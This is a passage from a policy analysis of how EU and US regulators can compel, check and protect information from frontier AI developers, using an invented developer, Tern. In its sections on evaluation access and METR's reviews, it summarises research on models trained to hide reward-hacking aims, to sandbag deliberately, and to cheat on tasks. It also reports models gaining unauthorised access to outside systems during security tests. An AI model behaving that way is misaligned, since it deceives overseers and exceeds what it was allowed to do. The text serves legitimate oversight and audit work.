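The AI Act tells officials how to handle the material but does not excuse the company from providing it. The European Commission's implementing regulation on procedure allows access for an evaluation to extend beyond source code to the weights, the computers that host the model and everything else the developer's employees can reach. Outside experts must maintain security protocols, which the Commission must assess before appointing the experts. Tern can object that an expert is not independent, and the Commission must consider whether the expert had a contract with Tern or another provider in the previous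 12 months.

One of the rules does create a security problem. The Commission can make a developer switch off logs of what evaluators do, to the extent necessary to protect the evaluation. This is understandable, because Tern could otherwise read the test questions and train its model to pass. But security staff use the same logs to spot intruders, and without them a thief who had stolen an evaluator's password would be harder to notice. Sealed logs, which Tern could open only after a suspected break-in, might protect both the evaluation and Tern's security.

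The best answer is usually to let officials see the material without giving them a copy. Article 78 takes a similar approach for police, immigration and asylum authorities that build their own high-risk systems. Their documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may read it or obtain a copy. Commercial developers have no such right, but the AI Office could offer Tern a similar arrangement for its most dangerous test results.

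Security therefore affects where and how a regulator reads something more than whether it is allowed to read it. Tern's position would be stronger if an authority asked it to send the weights by ordinary email. Article 78 requires adequate cybersecurity, so Tern could reasonably refuse until the authority had a safe way to receive them. The security objection is also strong against the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, which could put several companies' weights in one place.

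### Self-incrimination

People accused of crimes do not normally have to help prove their own guilt. A developer facing a large fine might claim similar protection, particularly if the regulator has no other evidence.

EU law gives companies a limited right against self-incrimination. In the 1980s the European Commission suspected plastics producers of fixing prices and ordered Orkem, a French chemicals company, to answer questions. The Court of Justice ruled in *Orkem v Commission* (1989) that a company must supply facts and existing documents, even if they help to prove a breach, but need not give answers that would amount to admitting one. The court annulled questions that pressed Orkem to explain the aims of the measures it had taken and how producers had shared out sales.

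If the AI Office asked Tern how many harmful answers its testers had recorded, Tern would have to answer. If it asked, "Why did you fail to carry out the evaluation that Article 55 requires?", Tern could refuse, because any direct answer would concede that it had failed. An official could avoid this by asking instead which evaluations Tern carried out and when. *Orkem* also doesn't protect an old email in which an engineer admitted skipping a test.

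Companies get less protection in the United States. The Supreme Court held in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) that a corporation has no privilege against self-incrimination, and in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that an employee who holds company records must produce them even if they incriminate him. He can still refuse to testify about his own conduct, so the Federal Trade Commission might get an engineer's messages without his explanation of them.

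European employees may soon face similar questions. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the AI Office inspect a company's EU offices and ask staff for oral explanations when it supervises certain finished systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These powers would probably cover Tern's chatbot, but they don't apply when the AI Office supervises the underlying model. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Court of Justice gave individuals a right to silence if their answers could expose them to penalties of a criminal nature, so an employee facing that risk would have more protection than Tern.

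### Legal advice

Before releasing a risky model, Tern's managers should ask a lawyer whether the release is legal. If a regulator could read the reply, they might not ask. Legal privilege exists to protect that conversation, and companies can invoke it against regulators as well as the public.

EU legal privilege covers only advice from an independent lawyer qualified in a European Economic Area country, and only if the advice relates to the client's rights of defence. In *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010), the Court of Justice refused to protect two emails between a manager and one of the company's own lawyers, which officials had copied during an inspection in Britain. It reasoned that an employed lawyer depends too much on the employer to be independent.

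American privilege covers in-house lawyers, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). The European Commission can therefore read an American developer's memo that privilege protects from the Federal Trade Commission. The European Commission can also read advice from an independent lawyer in San Francisco, unless she is also qualified in Europe. These EU cases come from competition law, and the implementing regulation contains no rule on privilege or self-incrimination, so Tern would have to persuade the AI Office or a court to apply the cases.

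Legal privilege protects a lawyer's advice, but not the facts behind it. Tern can't hide a failed test by sending the results to its lawyer. After hackers stole customer data from the American bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm commissioned a report on the breach from the security company Mandiant. A federal court in Virginia made the bank give the report to customers who were suing, because it would have needed a similar report anyway. A developer that asks its lawyers to order a routine safety test should expect a court to treat the test report the same way.

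Replying voluntarily also puts legal privilege at risk, because most American courts hold that a company that willingly shows privileged advice to one authority loses the protection against everyone else, including people who sue it. Courts are more likely to preserve the privilege if the company was forced to disclose the advice. Tern would therefore need to know whether a European "simple request" was binding before it showed the AI Office a memo by its American lawyers.

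### Free speech

American companies can also cite the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. This argument hardly exists in Europe. Tern might fairly object if a state made it publish its opinion on which political views are extreme, because officials could use the answer to press for changes.

X, Elon Musk's social network, challenged a California law that required large social media companies to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and similar categories. The state planned to publish the reports. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that X would probably succeed because these requirements made the company express views on controversial subjects. In 2025 California agreed not to enforce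 the requirements.

Musk's AI company, xAI, is making a similar argument about training data. In December 2025 it sued California over AB 2013, a law that requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets used to develop a generative AI system. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the owners or sources of the data, how many data points it contains, and whether it includes personal information or copyrighted work. xAI calls this a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

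*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that xAI wants judges to apply strict scrutiny to California's training-data disclosure law. Under that standard, the state would need a compelling interest and a rule closely fitted to it. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and takes its property, and that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors which data to collect. California answers that the required disclosures are factual statements about a product, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

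On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law. He treated the summaries as likely commercial speech, which the state has more freedom to regulate, and so applied a less demanding test. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he complained of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets but found xAI's property claim, as pleaded, unlikely to succeed. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but an injunction requires more than that.

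The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end, a good question because the statute's list of twelve topics is open-ended. By 28 November the court had not ruled, and AB 2013 remained in force. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law temporarily. Judge Bernal has paused the main case until the appeal is over.

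The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports the state. The institute, which usually defends free speech against governments, argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that help accurate information about products reach the public. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply. The summaries OpenAI and xAI have posted list broad categories, such as public internet data and material from third parties. If California accepts summaries that general, xAI will struggle to show what secret it has lost, though its case will improve if the state demands much more detail.

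Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, warns that the litigation could weaken transparency laws across the country. SB 53 might be more exposed than AB 2013, because a company's assessment of catastrophic risk involves more opinion than a list of datasets does. A state that lost such a case could still ask for the assessment in private, since the company would be answering an investigator rather than making a public statement.

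Even a demand for confidential disclosure has constitutional limits. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's rule that charities must give the attorney general confidential lists of their major donors. The state rarely used the lists to detect fraud, and it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of the confidential forms online. The case was about donors' freedom to associate, which a demand for test results doesn't affect, but judges are unlikely to be sympathetic to a regulator that collects files it never reads and then leaks them.

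In EU trade secrets law, freedom of expression more often helps people who reveal information, because the Trade Secrets Directive protects journalists and others who disclose a secret while exercising that freedom. Tern could invoke its own right not to speak under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but it would struggle to explain how a confidential answer about test results restricted its expression.

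### Cost, duplication and customers

Answering a long request can take engineers away from the safety work that the regulator wants them to do. This is a bigger burden for a start-up with twenty employees than for Google. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act therefore let smaller companies use a simplified form for their files on high-risk systems. For a large developer, the workload is a weak reason to send nothing, especially if the law already required the company to keep the record.

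Companies have a fairer complaint about duplication. After a death involving its chatbot, Tern could receive nearly the same questions from the AI Office, a privacy regulator and two American states. It would like to reply that the government already has the answer. But the confidentiality rules that companies want make it harder for authorities to share the answers they receive. For example, the European Union's amendments give the AI Office new powers to collect information about finished systems but restrict the use of that information to the purposes of the AI Act, so the office can't simply forward Tern's file to an authority enforcing privacy law.

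Some rules reduce the repetition. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, now request AI Act documents from the market surveillance authority, which asks the company for them if necessary. California's emergency office can designate a federal law or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that chooses to follow it also satisfies the state's reporting rules. Congress has not yet passed a law that would make this option very useful. Until it does, Tern's easiest solution is to keep one accurate account of each incident and adapt it for each authority.

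Developers also owe duties to their customers. A hospital that uses Tern's model probably has a contract that forbids Tern to share its conversations, and EU privacy law protects the patients even if the contract doesn't mention them. Such contracts normally allow disclosures that the law requires. A binding request also gives Tern a legal basis for handing over personal data that the AI Office needs, but Tern has to find another basis if the reply is voluntary.

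In the United States, companies can sometimes withhold information from a regulator because the law protects their customers' privacy. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits when certain online services may give the government the contents of users' messages, and it often requires a warrant. It is unsettled whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot, so a developer would have a decent argument for asking a court before handing over millions of them. The developer could still supply counts of conversations without disclosing their contents.

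### Redactions and restricted access

SB 53 lets a developer remove passages from the documents it publishes if necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. In the published version, the developer must describe what kind of information is missing and justify the omission, as far as it can without revealing what it removed.

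A useful notice might read: "We have removed two paragraphs on how the filter recognises requests about pathogens, because they would help attackers avoid it." A reader can judge whether that reason makes sense, whereas "Proprietary information removed" gives the reader almost nothing to assess. But SB 53 doesn't require any official to approve redactions, and someone who suspects that Tern has removed an embarrassing result can't check. The attorney general could probably subpoena the full text, which Tern must keep for five years.

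The European Commission's implementing regulation deals with disclosure to a different audience, a company's competitors. Suppose the AI Office is preparing to fine Quill, an invented competitor of Tern, and the Office's file includes Tern's test methods as a comparison. Quill has a right to defend itself and can hardly do so without seeing the evidence, but Tern does not want Quill's engineers to read its methods.

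Article 8 of the regulation gives Quill and its outside advisers different access to the Commission's file. After the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, Quill can get every document they mention, with business secrets removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, apart from officials' internal papers. Quill must name these advisers in advance, and they cannot be its employees. They cannot tell Quill what they have read or use it for anything except the case and related proceedings. If one of them joins Quill or another company in the same market during the investigation or within three years after it ends, the Commission must be told promptly.

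In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document even from these outsiders, if disclosing it would harm Tern more than it would help Quill's defence. The arrangement is sensible, but it relies on people's discretion. An expert who has learned why Tern's tests work better than everyone else's will find it hard to ignore that knowledge when advising her next client, and Tern would rarely be able to prove that she had used it.

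Article 9 prevents companies from making blanket confidentiality claims. The Commission can set Tern a deadline to justify each claim document by document, supply a version others may read, and briefly describe each redaction. If Tern does not do this, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission rejects a claim and plans to disclose the material, Tern has a week to object. The Commission can then issue a decision with reasons, but it must wait at least another week before disclosing the material, which gives Tern very little time to go to court.

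If Tern explains a confidentiality claim badly, Quill may read the document. Article 9 never allows Tern to withhold the document from the Commission. Article 9 applies to material that the Commission obtains for formal proceedings, while Article 78 protects what officials collect earlier. A company that volunteers documents for a case also agrees to let the other side see them under Article 8, so Tern should prepare a redacted version before offering to help.

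### A red-team report, line by line

Suppose Tern hired a red team (outside adversarial testers) to see whether Tern 2 would help with a biological weapon. Managers and lawyers then added comments to the testers' report. Tern has to publish a summary in California. The AI Office has made a binding request for the full report, which is also evidence in the case against Quill.

The table shows whether Tern could withhold each line. The third column covers only Quill's own staff, because Quill's named outside lawyers and experts could normally read whatever the AI Office holds.

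| Line in the report | From the public? | From Quill's staff? | From the AI Office? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Four outside testers spent 300 hours on the version that went on sale." | No. SB 53 requires Tern to disclose how far outsiders took part. | No | No |
| "The model gave dangerous help in 31 of 2,000 attempts." | Probably not. SB 53 requires a summary of the results. | Probably not | No |
| "This prompt got past the filter: ..." | Yes, for security | Yes | No, but Tern can ask for a secure transfer |
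| "The model listed these materials and steps: ..." | Yes, for public safety | Yes | No, but officials could agree to read it at Tern's office |
| "The filter compares each request with examples built in this way: ..." | Yes, as a trade secret | Yes | No |
| "St Anne's Hospital reported the same fault on 3 June." | The name, yes | The name, yes | The name only if officials don't need it |
| "Managers saw these results on 26 June and approved the release." | Yes | Probably | No. *Orkem* does not protect existing documents. |
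| Comment by Tern's in-house lawyer: "Releasing this now may breach Article 55." | Yes | Probably | No, if *Akzo* applies |
| The same advice from an independent lawyer in Brussels | Yes | Yes | Yes, as privileged advice |

If the Federal Trade Commission had demanded the report, Tern could have withheld the in-house lawyer's comment too. In either case, it should remove only the privileged comment, tell the regulator it has done so, and hand over the rest. Withholding the whole report because of that comment would be much harder to defend.

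Some of these answers would change with time. Tern could publish the prompt that got past the filter once it had fixed the filter and warned other developers whose models might share the weakness, but the list of materials and steps would still be dangerous.

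## How a regulator checks whether an answer is complete

When Tern removes a lawyer's comment from a report and says so, the regulator at least knows something is missing. A test that Tern never mentions is much harder to notice. Officials who suspect a gap can test the model themselves or compare Tern's answer with other evidence, such as its internal records or an employee's account.

### Testing the model under Article 92

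*Article 92*, in the European Commission's online text, gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose model. The office can check whether the provider complies with the AI Act if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, without having to show that the information was insufficient. If criminals used Tern's model in a series of break-ins, the office could start testing without first sending questions and waiting for a reply. On either ground, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

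The scientific panel can prompt an investigation of systemic risk by issuing a "qualified alert", which allows the AI Office to act but doesn't oblige it to. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must include the relevant facts and a justification. The Commission announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models and on how well people can monitor new ones, according to the European Commission.

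The office may begin with a structured dialogue about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. If the Commission then wants access to the model, it adopts a decision specifying the technical means, the components, the conditions and the time limit. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, the decision can also set a minimum speed and capacity for the connection. This can determine whether a test is possible at all. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 with Tern's chatbot produces dangerous medical advice. Testers need about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once:

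1 − (1 − 0.00001)^300,000 ≈ 0.95

If Tern limited them to 100 conversations a day, they would need more than eight years. The regulation forbids technical constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and that limit would surely count as one.

Testers may inspect and change the model's state while it is answering. The Commission can ask for the same access Tern's employees have, including to the weights, but only if such access suits the purpose of the evaluation. A dispute about Tern's copyright policy would not normally justify access to the weights. The Commission can fine a provider that denies access.

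The Commission can make Tern switch off its logs of the evaluation, which helps to prevent the kind of cheating Volkswagen practised. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Even with the logs off, testers would be wise to send some of their questions through ordinary customer accounts and compare the answers.

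### Who carries out the tests

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. It can choose them through a public call, which may produce a list for later use, or through an EU procurement procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which is probably the quickest route in an emergency.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with developers, and any recent contracts with them. This could be difficult, because people usually learn to test these models by working with the companies that build them. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates the most capable models, has partnered with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also gives the AI Office technical assistance.

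The regulation does not automatically exclude an expert with such ties. If the Commission read the regulation very strictly, it might be left with independent testers who had never examined a frontier model. An objection from Tern is a ground for ending an expert's appointment only if it "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't qualify, so Tern can't easily delay an evaluation by complaining about the evaluator.

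### Source code in high-risk systems

National authorities have a narrower power over finished systems in sensitive uses. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must give a market surveillance authority full access to its documentation and to the data it used for training, validation and testing. The authority can obtain the source code only on a reasoned request. It must also need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must have exhausted the tests and checks it could make with the data and documentation, or found them insufficient.

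This restriction probably hinders regulators less than it seems to. If a hiring tool rejects too many older applicants, the cause is more likely to lie in the training data or the model's learned parameters than in the tool's code. An authority could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age and count how often the result changes. It would need the code if, for example, it suspected that an engineer had written an age limit directly into the program. Article 92, by contrast, lets the Commission request source code and does not make this a last resort.

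### What different kinds of access reveal

Testers who can only enter inputs and read outputs can still find serious faults in a system. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians through three commercial programs that classified people by gender. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. The researchers needed no internal documents, but they knew what fault to look for, and it was common.

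Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditing a modern model takes more than sending it inputs and reading its outputs. A tester with the weights can calculate which inputs are likely to break the safeguards instead of having to guess, and can briefly retrain the model to find out whether an ability that seems absent is only suppressed. The paper argued that auditors should also see training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

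An experiment at Anthropic gave some support to this argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used in its training, and to conceal that aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden aim, and the team that could only query the model did not. Four teams are too few to measure how much the extra access helped, but the successful teams used methods that were unavailable to the fourth.

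Deeper access doesn't guarantee success either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by Britain's AI Security Institute, one group trained some models to deliberately underperform and another tried to identify them. Questioning failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Examining the models' internal signals looked more promising but wasn't reliable. Retraining on a single correct answer consistently restored the hidden performance, but it also improved some models that had not been trained to underperform.

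Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers gives testers a useful level of access between asking questions and examining the weights. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using another AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review found many cases of cheating on tasks and helped METR conclude that the model probably wasn't strategically underperforming. METR still relied partly on OpenAI's word. It gave OpenAI a checklist of questions about how the company had built and tested the model, and the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading.

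A regulator also needs to know that it is testing the right model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on a model's text output can miss a subtle substitution, such as a compressed version of the same model. An official with access to Tern's hosting computers could compare the model files directly.

| What testers can use | What they might find | What they could miss |
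|---|---|---|
| The product as customers get it | Common faults, and harmful requests that get past the filters | Rare faults, and abilities hidden by the filters |
| The model without filters, plus its written reasoning | Dangerous abilities, and some cheating | Aims or abilities that don't appear in the reasoning |
| The weights, with permission to retrain | Suppressed abilities, and some hidden aims | Which tests Tern ran and what its managers knew |
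| Internal records and staff | Tests Tern didn't report, and past incidents | Anything nobody recorded |

If the AI Office suspects that Tern ran a test and left it out of the model report, the model's weights won't show whether it did. The Office would need Tern's records, so an evaluation under Article 92 often won't replace a well-drafted request for documents.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

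The best evidence of what a company's summary can leave out comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its models. Anthropic removes some passages before publishing these reports, and METR has read fuller versions. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. For a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) saw five passages that the public did not.

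In May, METR (2026) published its review of a February report in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because later evidence, including its own tests, supported that conclusion. A regulator with only the report would not have had adequate grounds for the conclusion, even though it was right.

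Anthropic's next report, in August, included a section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The contents list of the *Risk Report* (2026) divides the section's argument into eight claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument for METR in October, using only Anthropic's internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

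Anthropic could have vetoed that review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

METR had much better access for its next assessment, on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Records and interviews were more useful than such access for assessing the speed of research.

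Brinsa also describes a difference between the public and private versions of the August report. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

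The public statement, "not yet by a factor of 2", was literally true, but a reader could take it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. A regulator deciding how urgently to act would want to know that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Asking "Is it more than two?" would have produced the same accurate but unhelpful answer. A better request would be for the central estimate, the range and the data behind them.

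In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Brinsa quotes METR admitting that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but urged Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

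### What a regulator could do differently

A regulator with power to compel documents could read what Anthropic withheld from readers of METR's report. Redactions in a published report therefore matter less to the AI Office if it asks for the unredacted version. Such a regulator could also insist on an answer, whereas Anthropic was free to decline METR's individual requests.

They matter more to a regulator that receives only summaries, such as California's emergency office, which gets Anthropic's own summaries of its assessments of internal use. The office is closer to the position of the public reading "not yet by a factor of 2" than to METR's.

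METR had one advantage over the AI Office, because Anthropic's researchers were willing to explain what the figures meant. The AI Office can't compel interviews when it supervises general-purpose models, and employees may be more guarded with a regulator that can fine their employer. The developers also cooperated in these reviews, and METR warned after its 2025 pilot that its methods would not withstand a developer that was trying to game the review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of assurance that reflect this problem, ranging from audits of limited length to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

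Companies can also give incomplete answers in good faith. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling files for METR, staff found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

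If a regulator had asked Tern in July how many such incidents there were, an answer of "three" would have been honest but wrong. The count became more accurate because staff had to collect the raw records for somebody else. A regulator should therefore ask which records the company searched, how it searched them and which ones it left out. Tern would then have to describe its search before vouching for the result, and might well notice the gap itself.

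### Employees, customers and other regulators

An employee can tell a regulator about a document the regulator wouldn't have known to request. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act, and the protection has applied since 2 August 2026. The directive forbids employers from dismissing or otherwise punishing someone who had reasonable grounds to believe their report was true. In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online channel that accepts anonymous reports and lets officials ask the sender further questions through a secure inbox.

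Suppose an engineer tells the office that on 12 June Tern tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, and left the result out of its report. The office can then ask for the results of the 12 June test. Tern would find it hard to call that request vague or unnecessary, and the request wouldn't reveal who had told the office. But most employees of the leading developers work outside the EU, and a European law may do little to help someone in San Francisco who loses their job for speaking to the office.

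In California, SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law to the attorney general, among others. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An engineer without those responsibilities who comes across a bad test result may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

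SB 53 also bars contracts that stop protected employees from making such reports. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's staff agreements discouraged employees from going to regulators. An agreement like this can keep employees silent even if no court would enforce it, because few of them will pay a lawyer to check.

Customers see faults that a company's testers may have missed or failed to report. Under Article 89 of the AI Act, a company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office. The complaint must describe the facts and explain which rule the provider has broken. If it leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let the company that complained comment before closing them. The Commission can later reopen a case it closed based on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so if Tern withheld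 a bad result, its case could be reopened. Ordinary users can also complain, but under Article 85 they complain to a national authority.

Regulators can also compare what a company tells different audiences. Confidentiality rules limit how far they can share files, but many company statements are public. Five days after METR published its November review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than what it had observed from current models. Companies word their filings carefully because investors can sue if a filing misleads them, so a safety regulator should read these filings alongside the risk reports.

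Some claims can be checked against ordinary business records. Suppose Tern tells the AI Office that it trained a model with 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold for systemic risk. Its cloud bill shows 10,000 chips running for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and Tern used 40 per cent of that capacity, the total is

10,000 × 7.8 million × 10^15 × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations.

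Tern may have an innocent explanation, such as several failed runs or other work on the same chips. But the office can use the bill to ask about a specific discrepancy, and Tern's accountants probably prepared the figures without thinking about the AI Act.

### Access to Mythos before August 2026

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and at first gave only selected organisations access. European officials wanted to know what the model could do, but the AI Office could not yet compel a developer to provide access. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on such models. Henna Virkkunen,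 the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, replied that requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models would become binding in August.

The offer was useful because ENISA supports the Commission on cybersecurity and can advise on how to defend against such a model. But ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act. A developer that offers access voluntarily can decide which body receives it and on what conditions, so it can choose an agency that has no power to fine it.

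Article 92 has since strengthened the Commission's position, but gaps remain. The American export order in June applied to every foreign person, including European officials. If Washington issued a similar order during an Article 92 evaluation, Anthropic would have to disobey either Washington or the Commission unless it got a licence. A developer might also argue that the AI Office can't evaluate a model the developer has never put on the EU market.

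### Staff, cost and leaks

In mid-2026, before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, Virkkunen said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. The office can also draw on the scientific panel, but most of the panel's members work in academia and have other jobs.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or roughly 27 weeks of one person's work, to examine one question at one company. If the AI Office did the same once a year at ten companies for each of the Code of Practice's four main risks (chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation), it would need about 1,100 weeks of work. The unit's 40 people, each working 44 weeks a year, have 1,760 weeks between them, so the evaluations would take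 more than 60 per cent of their time, not counting the time needed to read model reports.

In November 2026 three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter asking for more capacity to verify developers' claims, for example on computing power and test results. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined the letter. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They also want the EU to use its full range of powers if the answers to its requests are unsatisfactory.

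METR's reviews of a company that had invited it in found a miscounted survey, monitoring that looked weaker in private than in public, and an estimate of nearly two described as less than two. Companies that don't let reviewers in are unlikely to have more accurate reports.

Developers worry about leaks, with some reason. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything about its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as training information, is commercially sensitive. Attackers also target evaluators. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near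 misses and spent more on security.

Anthropic keeps the material on its own premises, which reduces the risk of a leak. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company has given six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, while keeping the right to require redactions. But a company that owns the evaluators' computers may be able to see what they are looking for. A regulator could work on the company's premises and bring its own computers for planning tests and writing up results. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, points out that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

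Cost is a stronger objection, because an assessment like METR's takes up company researchers' time as well as money. But the AI Office doesn't need to repeat every test. Suppose Tern reports 40 test results, ten of which are wrong, and the office repeats four of the tests at random. It has a 70 per cent chance of picking at least one wrong result. Tern wouldn't know in advance which four the office would choose, so it would have to be careful with all 40.

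Random checks can't find a forty-first test that Tern left out. To look for one, the office could ask for the logs from the computers Tern uses for evaluations. The logs should list each run with its date and model version. The office could then compare them with the model report and ask Tern to explain any run missing from the report.

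## What a refusal or a false answer costs

Suppose Tern tells the AI Office, in reply to a request, that it ran 40 safety tests on Tern 2, and a forty-first that went badly is then found in Tern's computer logs. The European Commission could fine Tern up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, which would be hundreds of millions of euros for a large developer. If Tern left the same result out of a document that California's SB 53 requires it to publish, the state could collect a penalty of at most $1 million for the violation.

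### The maximum penalties

The table lists the maximum penalty an authority can impose under each law. Percentages are of worldwide annual turnover, and where both a percentage and a fixed sum are listed, the higher one is the limit.

| Law | Not answering | Answering falsely |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | 3% or €15 million | 3% or €15 million |
| AI Act, Article 75c (systems a company builds on its own model) | 3% or €15 million, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover per day | 1% or €7.5 million |
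| AI Act, Article 99(5) (systems under national authorities) | Depends on national law | 1% or €7.5 million |
| Digital Services Act (very large platforms and search engines) | 1%, plus up to 5% of average daily turnover per day | The same |
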